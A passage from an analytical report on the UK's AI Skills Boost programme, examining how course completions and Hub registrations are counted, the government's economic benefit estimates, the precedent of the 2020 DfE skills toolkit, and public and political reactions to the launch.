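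The companies also count training in their own ways. Microsoft's UK chief executive said in the launch press release that the company had already trained more than 1.5 million people in AI in the UK. That is about 50% more than the one million course completions that all 11 partners had reported together. Microsoft may have included talks and workshops as well as finished courses, or counted from an earlier date. If it counted from an earlier date, it was already training many people before the programme began, and some of the million completions would probably have happened anyway.

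### Registrations on the Hub

On the day ministers announced the million courses, PwC UK said that "more than 2,000 users" had registered on the Hub in its first seven months. That is about 500 finished courses for every registered user, but the two figures measure different things, since a bank employee who took a course on the bank's own training system did not need the Hub. The low number of registrations shows that few people had found the website, but it can't be used to judge whether the partners counted correctly.

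Registrations rose sharply after the launch. The table uses PwC's figure and two written answers from UK Parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Registered learners | New registrations per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | About 2,000 | |
| 19 March | 55,952 | About 1,080 |
| 24 April | 65,965 | About 280 |

The daily rate fell by about three-quarters after the launch publicity passed. If it stayed at 280 a day until the end of 2030, the Hub would have around 540,000 registered learners, or about 5% of the target. The programme can therefore reach 10 million only if the partners train most of those people through their own websites, workplaces and customer lists. The number they train, which is unpublished, matters much more to the target than the website's faults, which matter less than the critics suppose.

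In March a member of the House of Lords asked how many people had registered and completed a course, and what proportion came from groups that the government considers digitally excluded. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, for the government, gave only the number of registrations, which doesn't measure learning. The Hub may not have the other figures, since many of its listings send people to other companies' sites.

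### Take-up since the launch

The latest official total is over 1.7 million completions, published in the UK government's press release of 8 June 2026, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. Enterprise Nation (2026), which had just become a partner, dated that total to April. No later count has been found, although ministers were still citing the programme in December.

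Partners reported about 700,000 more completions in roughly three months, or about 230,000 a month, up from about 130,000 a month before the launch. The free courses may have attracted many new learners. More organisations may also have started reporting figures, since 14 partners joined in January and the press release doesn't list the contributors.

Few of the 700,000 new completions can have come through the Hub. About 64,000 people registered there between the launch and late April, and each would have had to finish about 11 courses to account for the total.

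At 230,000 a month, the programme would pass 10 million completed courses in the spring of 2029, well ahead of schedule. A minister could then announce 10 million even if the number of people trained was half that or less. DSIT could prevent this confusion by asking each partner how many different people it had trained. Some people would still be counted by more than one company, but the total would be much closer to the number of people trained, which is what the target refers to.

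### The skills toolkit of 2020

The Department for Education (DfE) had similar trouble with an earlier scheme, and Patel reported in launch week that experts feared a repeat. The DfE opened its "skills toolkit" on 28 April 2020, during the first Covid-19 lockdown, to help people out of work improve their digital and number skills. Like the Hub, this government web page linked to courses made by others. Camden, in *'Deeply concerning': Minister's 'Skills Toolkit' figures prove inaccurate, DfE admits*, counted 79 courses from 14 providers, most of them businesses. Only two courses offered guidance from a live tutor.

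The DfE paid a firm it refused to name almost £800,000 for research, design, testing and software, and set aside just over £325,000 for advertising. The DfE developed none of the teaching, so the £1.1 million was for a page of links and its advertising.

People could use 39 of the 79 courses without registering, so the providers had no registrations to count for them. Three providers told Camden that they counted visits to a particular web address and gave the DfE that number as a measure of people starting a course. Anyone who clicked on a link and left immediately could therefore count as a learner in the official figures.

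Providers defined completion very differently. Corndel, a training company, told FE Week that it recorded a completion once a user had spent at least three minutes on one component of a course. The Good Things Foundation, a digital inclusion charity, recorded one when a learner reached the end of a resource and clicked a button to move on. Some other courses required people to sign up and submit assessments.

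DfE data from January 2021 appear in FE Week's *Top 20 most popular Skills Toolkit courses*. The course platform FutureLearn reported 3,614 registrations and 243 completions (7%) for a course on giving presentations, while Google reported 3,575 registrations and 2,204 completions (62%) for a course on digital marketing. Differences in counting probably explain part of the gap, though Google's learners may also have been keener.

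Ministers repeated these numbers in public and in Parliament. The DfE first had to retreat from a claim that 136,000 people had started courses in the opening month. It then told MPs there had been 97,615 starts and 16,219 completions by 30 September 2020, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Two weeks later, another answer gave 118,011 starts by 4 October. That implied more than 20,000 new learners in four days, and when Camden asked the DfE to confirm this, it couldn't. Meanwhile, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, called the toolkit's impact "transformational".

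In March 2021 Mary Gregory, a deputy director at the Office for Statistics Regulation, wrote to the DfE's chief statistician. Her letter, *Use of unpublished data during Parliamentary Questions*, pointed out that ministers had twice given Parliament unpublished figures. It asked the department to explain the data's limitations more fully, including which countries the data covered. The letter was milder than the reprimand described in Camden's *DfE knuckles rapped by stats watchdog over Skills Toolkit data*. Gregory welcomed the publication of the statistics and didn't raise the web hits or the three-minute completions.

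The DfE added warnings to its figures later that month. Camden reports in *DfE admits official Skills Toolkit completion data may just be starts* that the department conceded a completion "may simply represent that a user has accessed learning material". It also admitted that it didn't know which countries the learners were in, though it expected most to be in the UK. It stopped publishing the data after May 2022, when the totals stood at about 256,200 registrations and 51,700 completions. Camden reports in *Skills toolkit platform launched in lockdown is under review* that the department said it had no reliable statistics because some providers hadn't sent complete returns. The platform later closed.

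Nobody has shown that any AI Skills Boost partner counts three-minute visits as completions. But DSIT hasn't published a definition of a completed course, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied courses to both AI Skills Boost and the earlier DfE scheme. The public also knows less about the AI Skills Boost figures than about the DfE's, which the department eventually published with warnings and a breakdown by provider and course, including Google's.

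That precedent weakens DSIT's argument about commercial sensitivity. Companies may have good reason not to disclose how they train their own engineers, but it is harder to see why the number of people who finished a free beginners' course needs protecting in 2026 when the government published the same kind of figure in 2021. Pember, the adult education specialist who criticised both schemes, concluded that take-up and results matter more than registrations.

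### The £7.5 billion estimate

DSIT estimated the economic benefit of the training by multiplying three numbers. The average UK worker added about £77,000 of value to the economy in 2024, measured as gross value added (GVA), which is the value of what people produce minus the goods and services they use up in producing it. The programme aims to train 10 million workers, and DSIT assumed that training would raise each one's output by 1%:

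£77,000 × 10,000,000 × 1% = £7.7 billion a year

DSIT says the benefit would be "over £7.5 billion" a year once the programme had met its target, so the figure is not an estimate of what the courses have achieved so far.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 1%, which no one measured. DSIT calls the assumption cautious and cites two pieces of research in support. One, from the International Monetary Fund, found that UK workers with AI skills earn about 7.5% to 8% more than others in the same occupation. The other, a review, links AI use to large productivity gains.

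Neither is good evidence of what a short course achieves. People with AI skills may earn more because they are more experienced, more ambitious or employed by richer firms. A pay premium for AI skills in general is also a poor guide to what someone gains from learning to draft an email with a chatbot. And workers have to use AI to gain from it, but many won't start using it just because they took a course. The research makes a gain of 1% conceivable, but gives no reason to prefer that figure to 0.1% or 2%.

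A 1% gain is about 22 minutes in a 37-hour week, which a regular chatbot user could plausibly save. But DSIT's estimate assumes an average gain of 1% across all 10 million people, including those who never use a chatbot again. If only one learner in five gained 1% and the rest gained nothing, the benefit would be about £1.5 billion. If the programme delivered 10 million courses and each person took two, the benefit from those 5 million people would be £3.9 billion, even with DSIT's assumed 1% gain. DSIT acknowledges that its estimate is "highly uncertain".

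### The £140 billion estimate

In the second paragraph of the launch press release, ministers used a much larger figure of up to £140 billion a year. They correctly attributed it to wider adoption of AI, but a reader could easily have mistaken it for the value of the training. It is the top of a range, starting at £55 billion, that DSIT calculated from work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD estimated that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to UK labour productivity growth over a decade.

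DSIT's medium case shows how it converted this into pounds. DSIT assumed that AI adoption would grow by the same proportion each year, from 5% in 2024 to 47% in 2034. Adoption would then be 19.2% in 2030, which is 40.8% of the 2034 level. Extra growth of 0.97% a year for ten years would make the economy 10.1% more productive by 2034. DSIT assumed that 40.8% of this gain would arrive by 2030, making the economy 4.1% more productive by then. In a forecast economy of £2,840 billion, that is worth about £117 billion.

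DSIT published the full working only for the medium case. The other rows in the table apply the same formula to DSIT's slow and rapid cases.

| Case | Adoption in 2034 | Adoption in 2030 | Productivity gain by 2034 | Gain by 2030 | Extra GVA in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30% | 14.7% | 4.0% | 1.9% | About £55 billion |
| Medium | 47% | 19.2% | 10.1% | 4.1% | About £117 billion |
| Rapid | 60% | 22.2% | 13.5% | 5.0% | About £140 billion |

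The calculation behind the £140 billion estimate does not include the number of people who take a course, so the programme's failure would change the estimate only if it slowed AI adoption. Training may well speed up adoption, but DSIT doesn't estimate by how much. Its own figure for the courses is about a twentieth of the £140 billion.

The model's starting point is also questionable. It begins with 5% adoption in 2024, but according to the launch press release, one in six UK businesses (about 17%) were using AI in mid-2025, which is already close to the medium case for 2030. The 5% may refer to a stricter definition of adoption. If it doesn't, the model is wrong about how much of the change was still to come.

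### Where the £400 billion comes from

An even larger figure, £400 billion, has been used in several ways. Smith of Skills England wrote on launch day that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, but that a lack of skills was holding the country back. In the government's press release, a Google Cloud executive linked "over £400 billion" to training in AI, while LinkedIn's head of public policy linked it to AI in general. Adobe (2026), a software company that joined the programme in June, linked £400 billion to closing a gap in essential digital skills among 18% of workers.

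The government's version of the £400bn figure goes back to at least October 2025. The headline of its press release, *Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap*, presents the sum as the size of a skills gap, but the text describes it as the possible gain from AI adoption. The release cites the government's own AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 as its source, rather than the research behind it.

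Critics have said that the figure came from a consultancy's report about Google's technology, though this is unconfirmed. Google's use of the figure fits the claim, but LinkedIn and Adobe have used it too, and any of the three could have taken it from the government. If the critics are right, ministers have been promoting company-made courses with a figure from research about one of those companies' products. The figure could still be correct, but its origin would be embarrassing and a good reason to check the method.

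The figure's bigger problem is that it clashes with DSIT's own modelling. On the day Smith wrote of £400 billion by 2030, DSIT published a maximum of £140 billion for that year. The two might be compatible if £400 billion is a total over several years. DSIT's medium-case figures for each year from 2025 to 2030 add up to about £420 billion, though the similarity may be a coincidence. No one who quoted the £400 billion said whether it was a yearly gain or a running total.

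### Evidence on pay and output

*Building an AI-ready workforce* (Grant, 2026), published in September, presents a study by the Learning and Work Institute, a research organisation, and the Rigby Foundation. The study estimates that AI could bring a net productivity gain of up to £80 billion by 2035. That is little more than half of DSIT's upper figure, and for a date five years later. Boston Consulting Group suggested in June that AI could add up to £1 trillion over ten years. These forecasts differ too widely to be a good basis for judging any training scheme.

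The institute's findings on how businesses use AI support ministers' decision to aim at least two million of the places at people in small and medium-sized firms. A quarter of large firms use AI extensively, compared with 11% of small ones, and 26% of small organisations don't use it at all. But the institute's recommendations go well beyond beginners' courses and include better leadership skills, more flexible technical qualifications and stronger incentives for employers to invest in training. *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the incentives would include a tax credit for skills.

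Enterprise Nation's survey of 1,320 small businesses, published in June, also suggests that training can address only some of the barriers to using technology. Cost was the most common barrier, at 53%, followed by skills at 46% and time at 37%. A free 20-minute course helps with skills and takes little time, but it doesn't pay for the software a firm would then want to use.

None of this research tests whether people earn or produce more after taking a short AI course. Singapore keeps better records than the UK, but they provide only part of an answer. Its Ministry of Education (2026) reported that 8,000 people completed its career-change programmes in information and communications technology between June 2022 and March 2025, and that 44% found new work within six months. Without a comparison group, this figure doesn't show how many would have found work anyway. The ministry did not track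 their wages, because many other things affect pay, and it doesn't generally track whether people find jobs after shorter courses.

Baroness Lloyd told peers in April that the government would assess the Hub's value for money using data on usage, surveys of learners' skills and job prospects, and measures of time and money saved at work. Surveys would help, but people who choose to take a course may already be keener on AI than their colleagues. Comparing them with similar workers who hadn't taken a course would be more convincing, and tax records could show whether the two groups' pay diverged.

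It is less clear whether the partners' courses will get such an evaluation. A week after Lloyd's answer, Narayan told MPs that the government evaluates all the AI training it funds, and listed conversion courses, a pilot fund for employers, apprenticeships and bootcamps, but not AI Skills Boost. The programme's partners provide their courses at no cost to government, and Narayan promised only to keep tracking the delivery of those courses.

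## What surveys and social media show about public opinion

No pollster seems to have asked the public about AI Skills Boost. Supporters and critics both use surveys about AI in general instead, and critics can also point to a burst of hostile posts around the launch. Pollsters put the same questions to a sample chosen to match the adult population, so their results include people who had never given the subject much thought, while posts come only from people who cared enough to write them.

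### The Ada Lovelace Institute survey

Both critical articles take figures from a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that the institute surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. Parker, an associate director at the institute, was arguing for stricter regulation, and the survey was entirely about regulation. The institute had published the results by December, so respondents could not have been reacting to the January launch.

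The articles give different accounts of the best-known figure, 84%. The table compares their accounts of this and two other figures with the institute's.

| Figure | Computer Weekly | Tech Policy Press | The institute's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | Feel excluded from decisions about AI and mistrust key institutions | Fear that government will put its partnerships with Big Tech before the public interest when regulating AI | Are concerned about government putting the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI |
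| 91% | Put safe and fair use before economic gain and speed of adoption | Not used | Think it important that AI systems treat people fairly |
| 51% | Not used | Don't trust Big Tech to act in the public interest | Don't trust large technology companies to act in the public interest |

Tech Policy Press reports the 84% figure correctly. The mistake in Computer Weekly probably arose from the wording of the institute's press release, which a news site republished as *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025). One of its bullet points begins by saying that the public feel "disenfranchised and excluded from AI decision-making, and mistrust key institutions", and ends with the 84%. The ten writers in Computer Weekly seem to have attached the number to the opening words. Five of them gave the correct version days later in the second article.

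Even that version makes the question sound closer to AI Skills Boost than it was. The word "partnerships", which suggests schemes like this one, comes from the press release. Parker's wording is in quotation marks and is probably closer to the questionnaire, and it mentions only the needs of the technology sector. Someone could worry about companies' influence over AI law and still be happy to take a free course from Google.

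The Computer Weekly writers also combined two separate findings to get their 91%. That figure is the share of people who think fairness is important, which few would deny. When the institute asked about trade-offs, 89% agreed that AI products should wait until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". Almost three-quarters agreed that some uses should be restricted or banned on ethical or social grounds despite their economic benefits. Most people do share the writers' view, but the majority is smaller than 91% when the question mentions the economy. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the true majorities may be smaller.

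Carmi and colleagues accurately report that 51% of people distrust technology companies, and that more distrust government (59%) and social media companies (69%). But 44% do trust technology companies, according to the headline of the republished press release. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about two percentage points, so the public is fairly evenly divided over the kind of company that makes the courses. The public trusts government less than it trusts technology companies, which is awkward both for ministers, who hope a government-backed badge will reassure employers, and for the critics, who want government to pay for independent teaching.

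Neither article mentions the finding closest to the critics' main complaint. The institute asked whether the government should give priority to supporting UK AI companies, even if that meant going without more powerful products from abroad. Parker reports that less than a quarter of people disagreed. This is better evidence of public support for digital sovereignty than anything the critics cite, because the question mentions the drawback. But Parker doesn't give the share who agreed, so supporters could still be a minority if many people had no opinion.

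### Workers' confidence

In the press release launching the programme, the UK government cited a finding that only 21% of workers feel confident using AI at work. The figure comes from AI Skills for Life and Work, the research project that also produced Procter's review. The UK government's *AI skills for life and work general public survey findings* describes a survey that the polling company Ipsos conducted for the project between 29 February and 7 March 2024. Ipsos questioned 1,189 adults from a panel that it recruits at random, a stronger method than asking for volunteers. If the 21% comes from this survey, as seems likely, it was almost two years old when ministers used it to justify the programme, and people's experience of AI had changed a great deal in the meantime.

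The figure helps the government because it suggests that many workers could use some training, but it has no bearing on who should provide that training. It also measures confidence rather than competence, so a course that made people more confident but no better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes would raise the figure and do some harm.

Other results from the project are less helpful to ministers. According to WeAreTheCity, a website about women's careers, 26% of men but only 16% of women felt confident using AI in their jobs, and six in ten people neither used AI at work nor planned to. A free course is less useful to them than to people who want to use AI but don't know how. Carmi and colleagues complain that the Hub leaves no room for people who would rather avoid AI. Some of the six in ten may feel that way, though others probably have jobs in which AI is of little use.

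Ipsos also found that 73% of adults had used AI in their daily lives in the past month, but only 28% felt confident using AI tools in daily life, and 17% could explain AI in detail. Supporters of the programme can cite the low confidence. The low share who could explain AI is more useful to critics, because Skills England's benchmark for the badged courses doesn't require anyone to learn what AI is.

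In a more recent YouGov poll, *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI*, 32% said they used it in their current job, and a further 6% had done so but stopped. Use was much higher in IT and telecoms (66%) and finance (57%). The most common tasks were summarising information, research, and editing or checking text, which are similar to those the government's courses cover. YouGov also says in its headline that workers don't use AI "to do very much", which supports ministers' view that there is room for training.

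In the same poll, 58% of the workers who used AI used Microsoft's Copilot and 48% used ChatGPT, far more than used any other tool. This supports the critics' claim that British offices already depend on American AI. But workers didn't need a government course to start using it, so the figures don't show that the courses caused this dependence.

### Dislike of AI companies, and use of their products

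Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*, for which YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults in December 2025, found that 69% were concerned about AI and 19% were excited. Productivity at work, the subject of the courses, was one of the few areas where people expected AI to do good. The survey could reasonably support both criticism of the government's general enthusiasm for AI and the case for using AI to improve productivity at work.

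AI companies were still unpopular in the autumn of 2026, when about three in five Britons had an unfavourable view of them, according to Hale (2026) in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. The pollsters and the institute asked different questions about different groups of companies, so comparing this figure with the institute's 51% can't show whether distrust had grown. People asked about "AI companies" may also not think of the ones behind the courses. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't partners in the programme, while many people know Microsoft and Amazon mainly for other products. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling firms were far more unpopular than AI companies.

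Many people evidently use AI products from companies they don't much like, as they do with banks and energy suppliers. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite their concerns, especially about privacy and trust. Distrust may still keep some people away. Carmi and colleagues write that government research displayed on the Hub shows people avoiding AI because they mistrust the companies that make it. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute argued in the press release that people who don't trust policy to protect them are less likely to adopt new technology.

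In the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action*, 56% of people who had never used AI saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it weekly. Supporters of the programme might take this as evidence that people grow less worried once they try AI. Experience may well calm some fears, but people who think AI is dangerous are also less likely to try it, and that alone could produce such a gap. Researchers would have to question the same people before and after a course to tell the two explanations apart. The critics wouldn't necessarily welcome a fall in worry anyway, since they think some of the worry is justified.

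None of these surveys asked people who should teach them about AI. A pollster could settle much of the argument by describing the same free course to several groups, telling each that a different organisation had made it, such as Microsoft or a British university, and asking whether they would take it.

### The posts that The Poke collected

The online reaction to the launch was scornful, at least where journalists looked. The British humour website The Poke published the best-known record of that reaction, *The UK Government's enthusiastic launch of free AI training for all* (2026), on 29 January, the day after the launch. It was billed as "17 frank nopes". The first nine, nearly all from the social network Bluesky, contain most of the complaints that later appeared in the longer articles.

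The historian Greg Jenner objected to companies teaching people about their own products: "We don't need AI training sponsored by the tech firms selling it." He wanted education about what AI can't do and the dangers of relying on it. Carmi, Duarte and others had made a very similar case for critical AI literacy in their July 2025 open letter to the government. The objection had support beyond the two critical articles.

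Aviv Or wanted the government to spend its money on courses in critical thinking and digital literacy, and described the AI training as a lesson in surrendering one's mental and creative abilities to an algorithm. Pete Olusoga wrote a short mock training course, which taught that AI is useless, that it is "killing the planet" and that people should stop using it. Nick Stone also raised the environment, in a joke about a pocket calculator that boils the sea. But Stone was writing about teaching children, and AI Skills Boost is for adults, so his post may have been about another policy.

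Theo Priestley called the scheme a massive deal at taxpayers' expense that would boost user numbers for unprofitable AI companies, and Carmi and colleagues later argued much the same. The claim about taxpayers is wrong, or at least badly exaggerated, because the companies provide the badged courses at no cost to the government and the public money in dispute went to PwC.

Others didn't want AI. "Just show me how to turn it off and uninstall it", wrote a user called Roy. Athena Kugblenu thought that anyone who needed the government's help to use AI shouldn't go near it. To satisfy Roy, a course from any provider would have to teach people how to refuse AI, which is one of the things the critics ask for.

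AI's mistakes get little attention in the posts themselves. The clearest example is a Guardian report that Google's AI summaries had given misleading health advice, which The Poke's editor placed above the numbered posts as a retort to Kendall. The newspaper had posted it on 2 January, almost four weeks before the launch, so it wasn't a reaction to the scheme.

None of these writers complains that the companies are American. Jenner mentions "tech firms" and Priestley "AI companies", and both objections would apply equally to a British firm. The Poke itself brought in American billionaires, joking in its introduction that the news would delight the world's "Musks, Bezoses and Altmans". Digital sovereignty, the main theme of the Computer Weekly article, seems to have mattered more to specialists than to the people making jokes on launch day.

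The collection is good evidence that people were raising certain objections from the first day, but it can't show how common those objections were. An editor chose the posts for The Poke, a humour site, where angry jokes are more useful than polite interest in the courses. Most of the posts came from one network, where hostility to AI is common. They appeared between the evening before the launch and the following evening, and none of the writers describes taking a course, so they were reacting to the announcement. The Poke itself qualified its claim that Kendall's message fell on stony ground with the words "online, at least".

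### How the "bookmarks site" post spread

The programmer Mahad Kalam started a different criticism on launch day, writing that the government had paid PwC £4.1 million for a "bookmarks site". Two days later the post reached an international audience through *The UK Paid $5.65 Million For a Bookmarks Site* (2026), a short summary on the long-running technology news site Slashdot. Programmers also argued about it on the forum Hacker News, where some blamed public procurement rules more than PwC.

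Kalam was right about most of what a visitor could see. The price matches the official award notice, which Kalam linked to. Courses opened on other companies' sites, such as Salesforce's free learning platform, and the copyright lesson taught American law, as Lovelace independently established the same day. Kalam also noticed that PwC itself admitted the site didn't properly meet accessibility standards, which supports the accessibility complaint better than anything Content Design London offered in its much longer review.

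Kalam went too far in treating the contract price as the price of the website. The contract also covered research, outreach to attract learners and support for businesses, according to an April answer published by UK Parliament. Kalam's claim that small British firms could have built a better site for less than 5% of the cost implies a price below about £205,000. DSIT later offered up to £1.5 million for a replacement, so Kalam's figure was probably too low for a full service, though it may have been enough for the pages Kalam saw.

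Kalam also predicted that "almost no one" would use the site. Nearly 56,000 people had registered within two months, a sizeable number but a tiny share of 10 million workers. The revenue of nearly $60 billion that Kalam cited in criticising PwC is for its worldwide network of firms, which includes the British one.

The story became a little less accurate as others repeated it. Kalam had written that PwC "delivered" the main site for £4.1 million. Slashdot said the money was paid "to build" the Hub, and Computer Weekly made the same mistake the following week, though it may not have got it from Slashdot. The Daily Telegraph's report was hostile but more accurate, judging by the summary on evinfo.info, which says the money was for building the site, organising the courses and researching skills gaps.

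Slashdot's readers left 18 comments, many of them jokes about price. One offered to do the work in a day for $800, and another said they could have done it for $4 million. A former consultant guessed a price of about a tenth of what PwC received. One reader thought the government had "got off very cheap" if the site worked, and blamed procurement rules so complicated that only the largest companies can cope with them. The people who made these estimates know how to build websites, but they were pricing only what they could see in a browser, and their figures vary too widely to help judge value for money.

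American technology companies are hardly mentioned in this argument either. Kalam complained, on patriotic grounds, that British web developers had lost work to PwC, but his complaint had nothing to do with who made the courses. Someone who read about the site only on Slashdot would have learned that it was expensive and shoddy, but might not have known about the dispute over sovereignty.

### Politicians and supporters

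The Conservatives took up the complaint about waste, telling the Telegraph that the site was "embarrassing" and that the government was "wasting taxpayers' money". Their remarks are closer to Kalam's post than to either critical article. An opposition party has an obvious interest in calling public spending wasteful, and this was easy to criticise. Labour defended the scheme that week by saying that free courses would modernise the economy and protect workers whose jobs AI might threaten, which didn't answer the complaint about the site.

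Later questions in Parliament were also mostly practical, about take-up and value for money. Concern about American suppliers came up mainly in committees looking at government purchasing and access to AI models. Politicians seem to have treated the programme's website and the country's dependence on foreign technology as separate subjects.

Favourable reactions came mostly from organisations. ICAS, a professional body for chartered accountants founded in Scotland, is not one of the programme's partners, so its welcome is more useful evidence than most. In *Free AI training for all adults*, Marjoribanks (2026) told ICAS members that the scheme was a chance to learn new skills at no cost and showed how seriously the government was taking AI. She expected the courses to give everyone practical skills and confidence, but she was writing three weeks after the launch and was not reporting the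 experience of people who had taken them.

Umang Paw, PwC's chief technology officer in the UK, said that wider access to training was "how we ensure no one gets left behind". PwC was paid to build the Hub, so its approval counts for little. PwC UK's press release also cites survey evidence that only 25% of UK chief executives felt confident that they could attract high-quality AI talent, compared with 42% worldwide. That is a real worry for employers, but the chief executives presumably had specialists in mind, and a beginner's course won't produce them.

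The people who signed up are the largest group to have reacted to the programme, far outnumbering those who joked about it, but registering isn't the same as approving. One of the Slashdot commenters who called the site a facade described in some detail what happens after a user registers.
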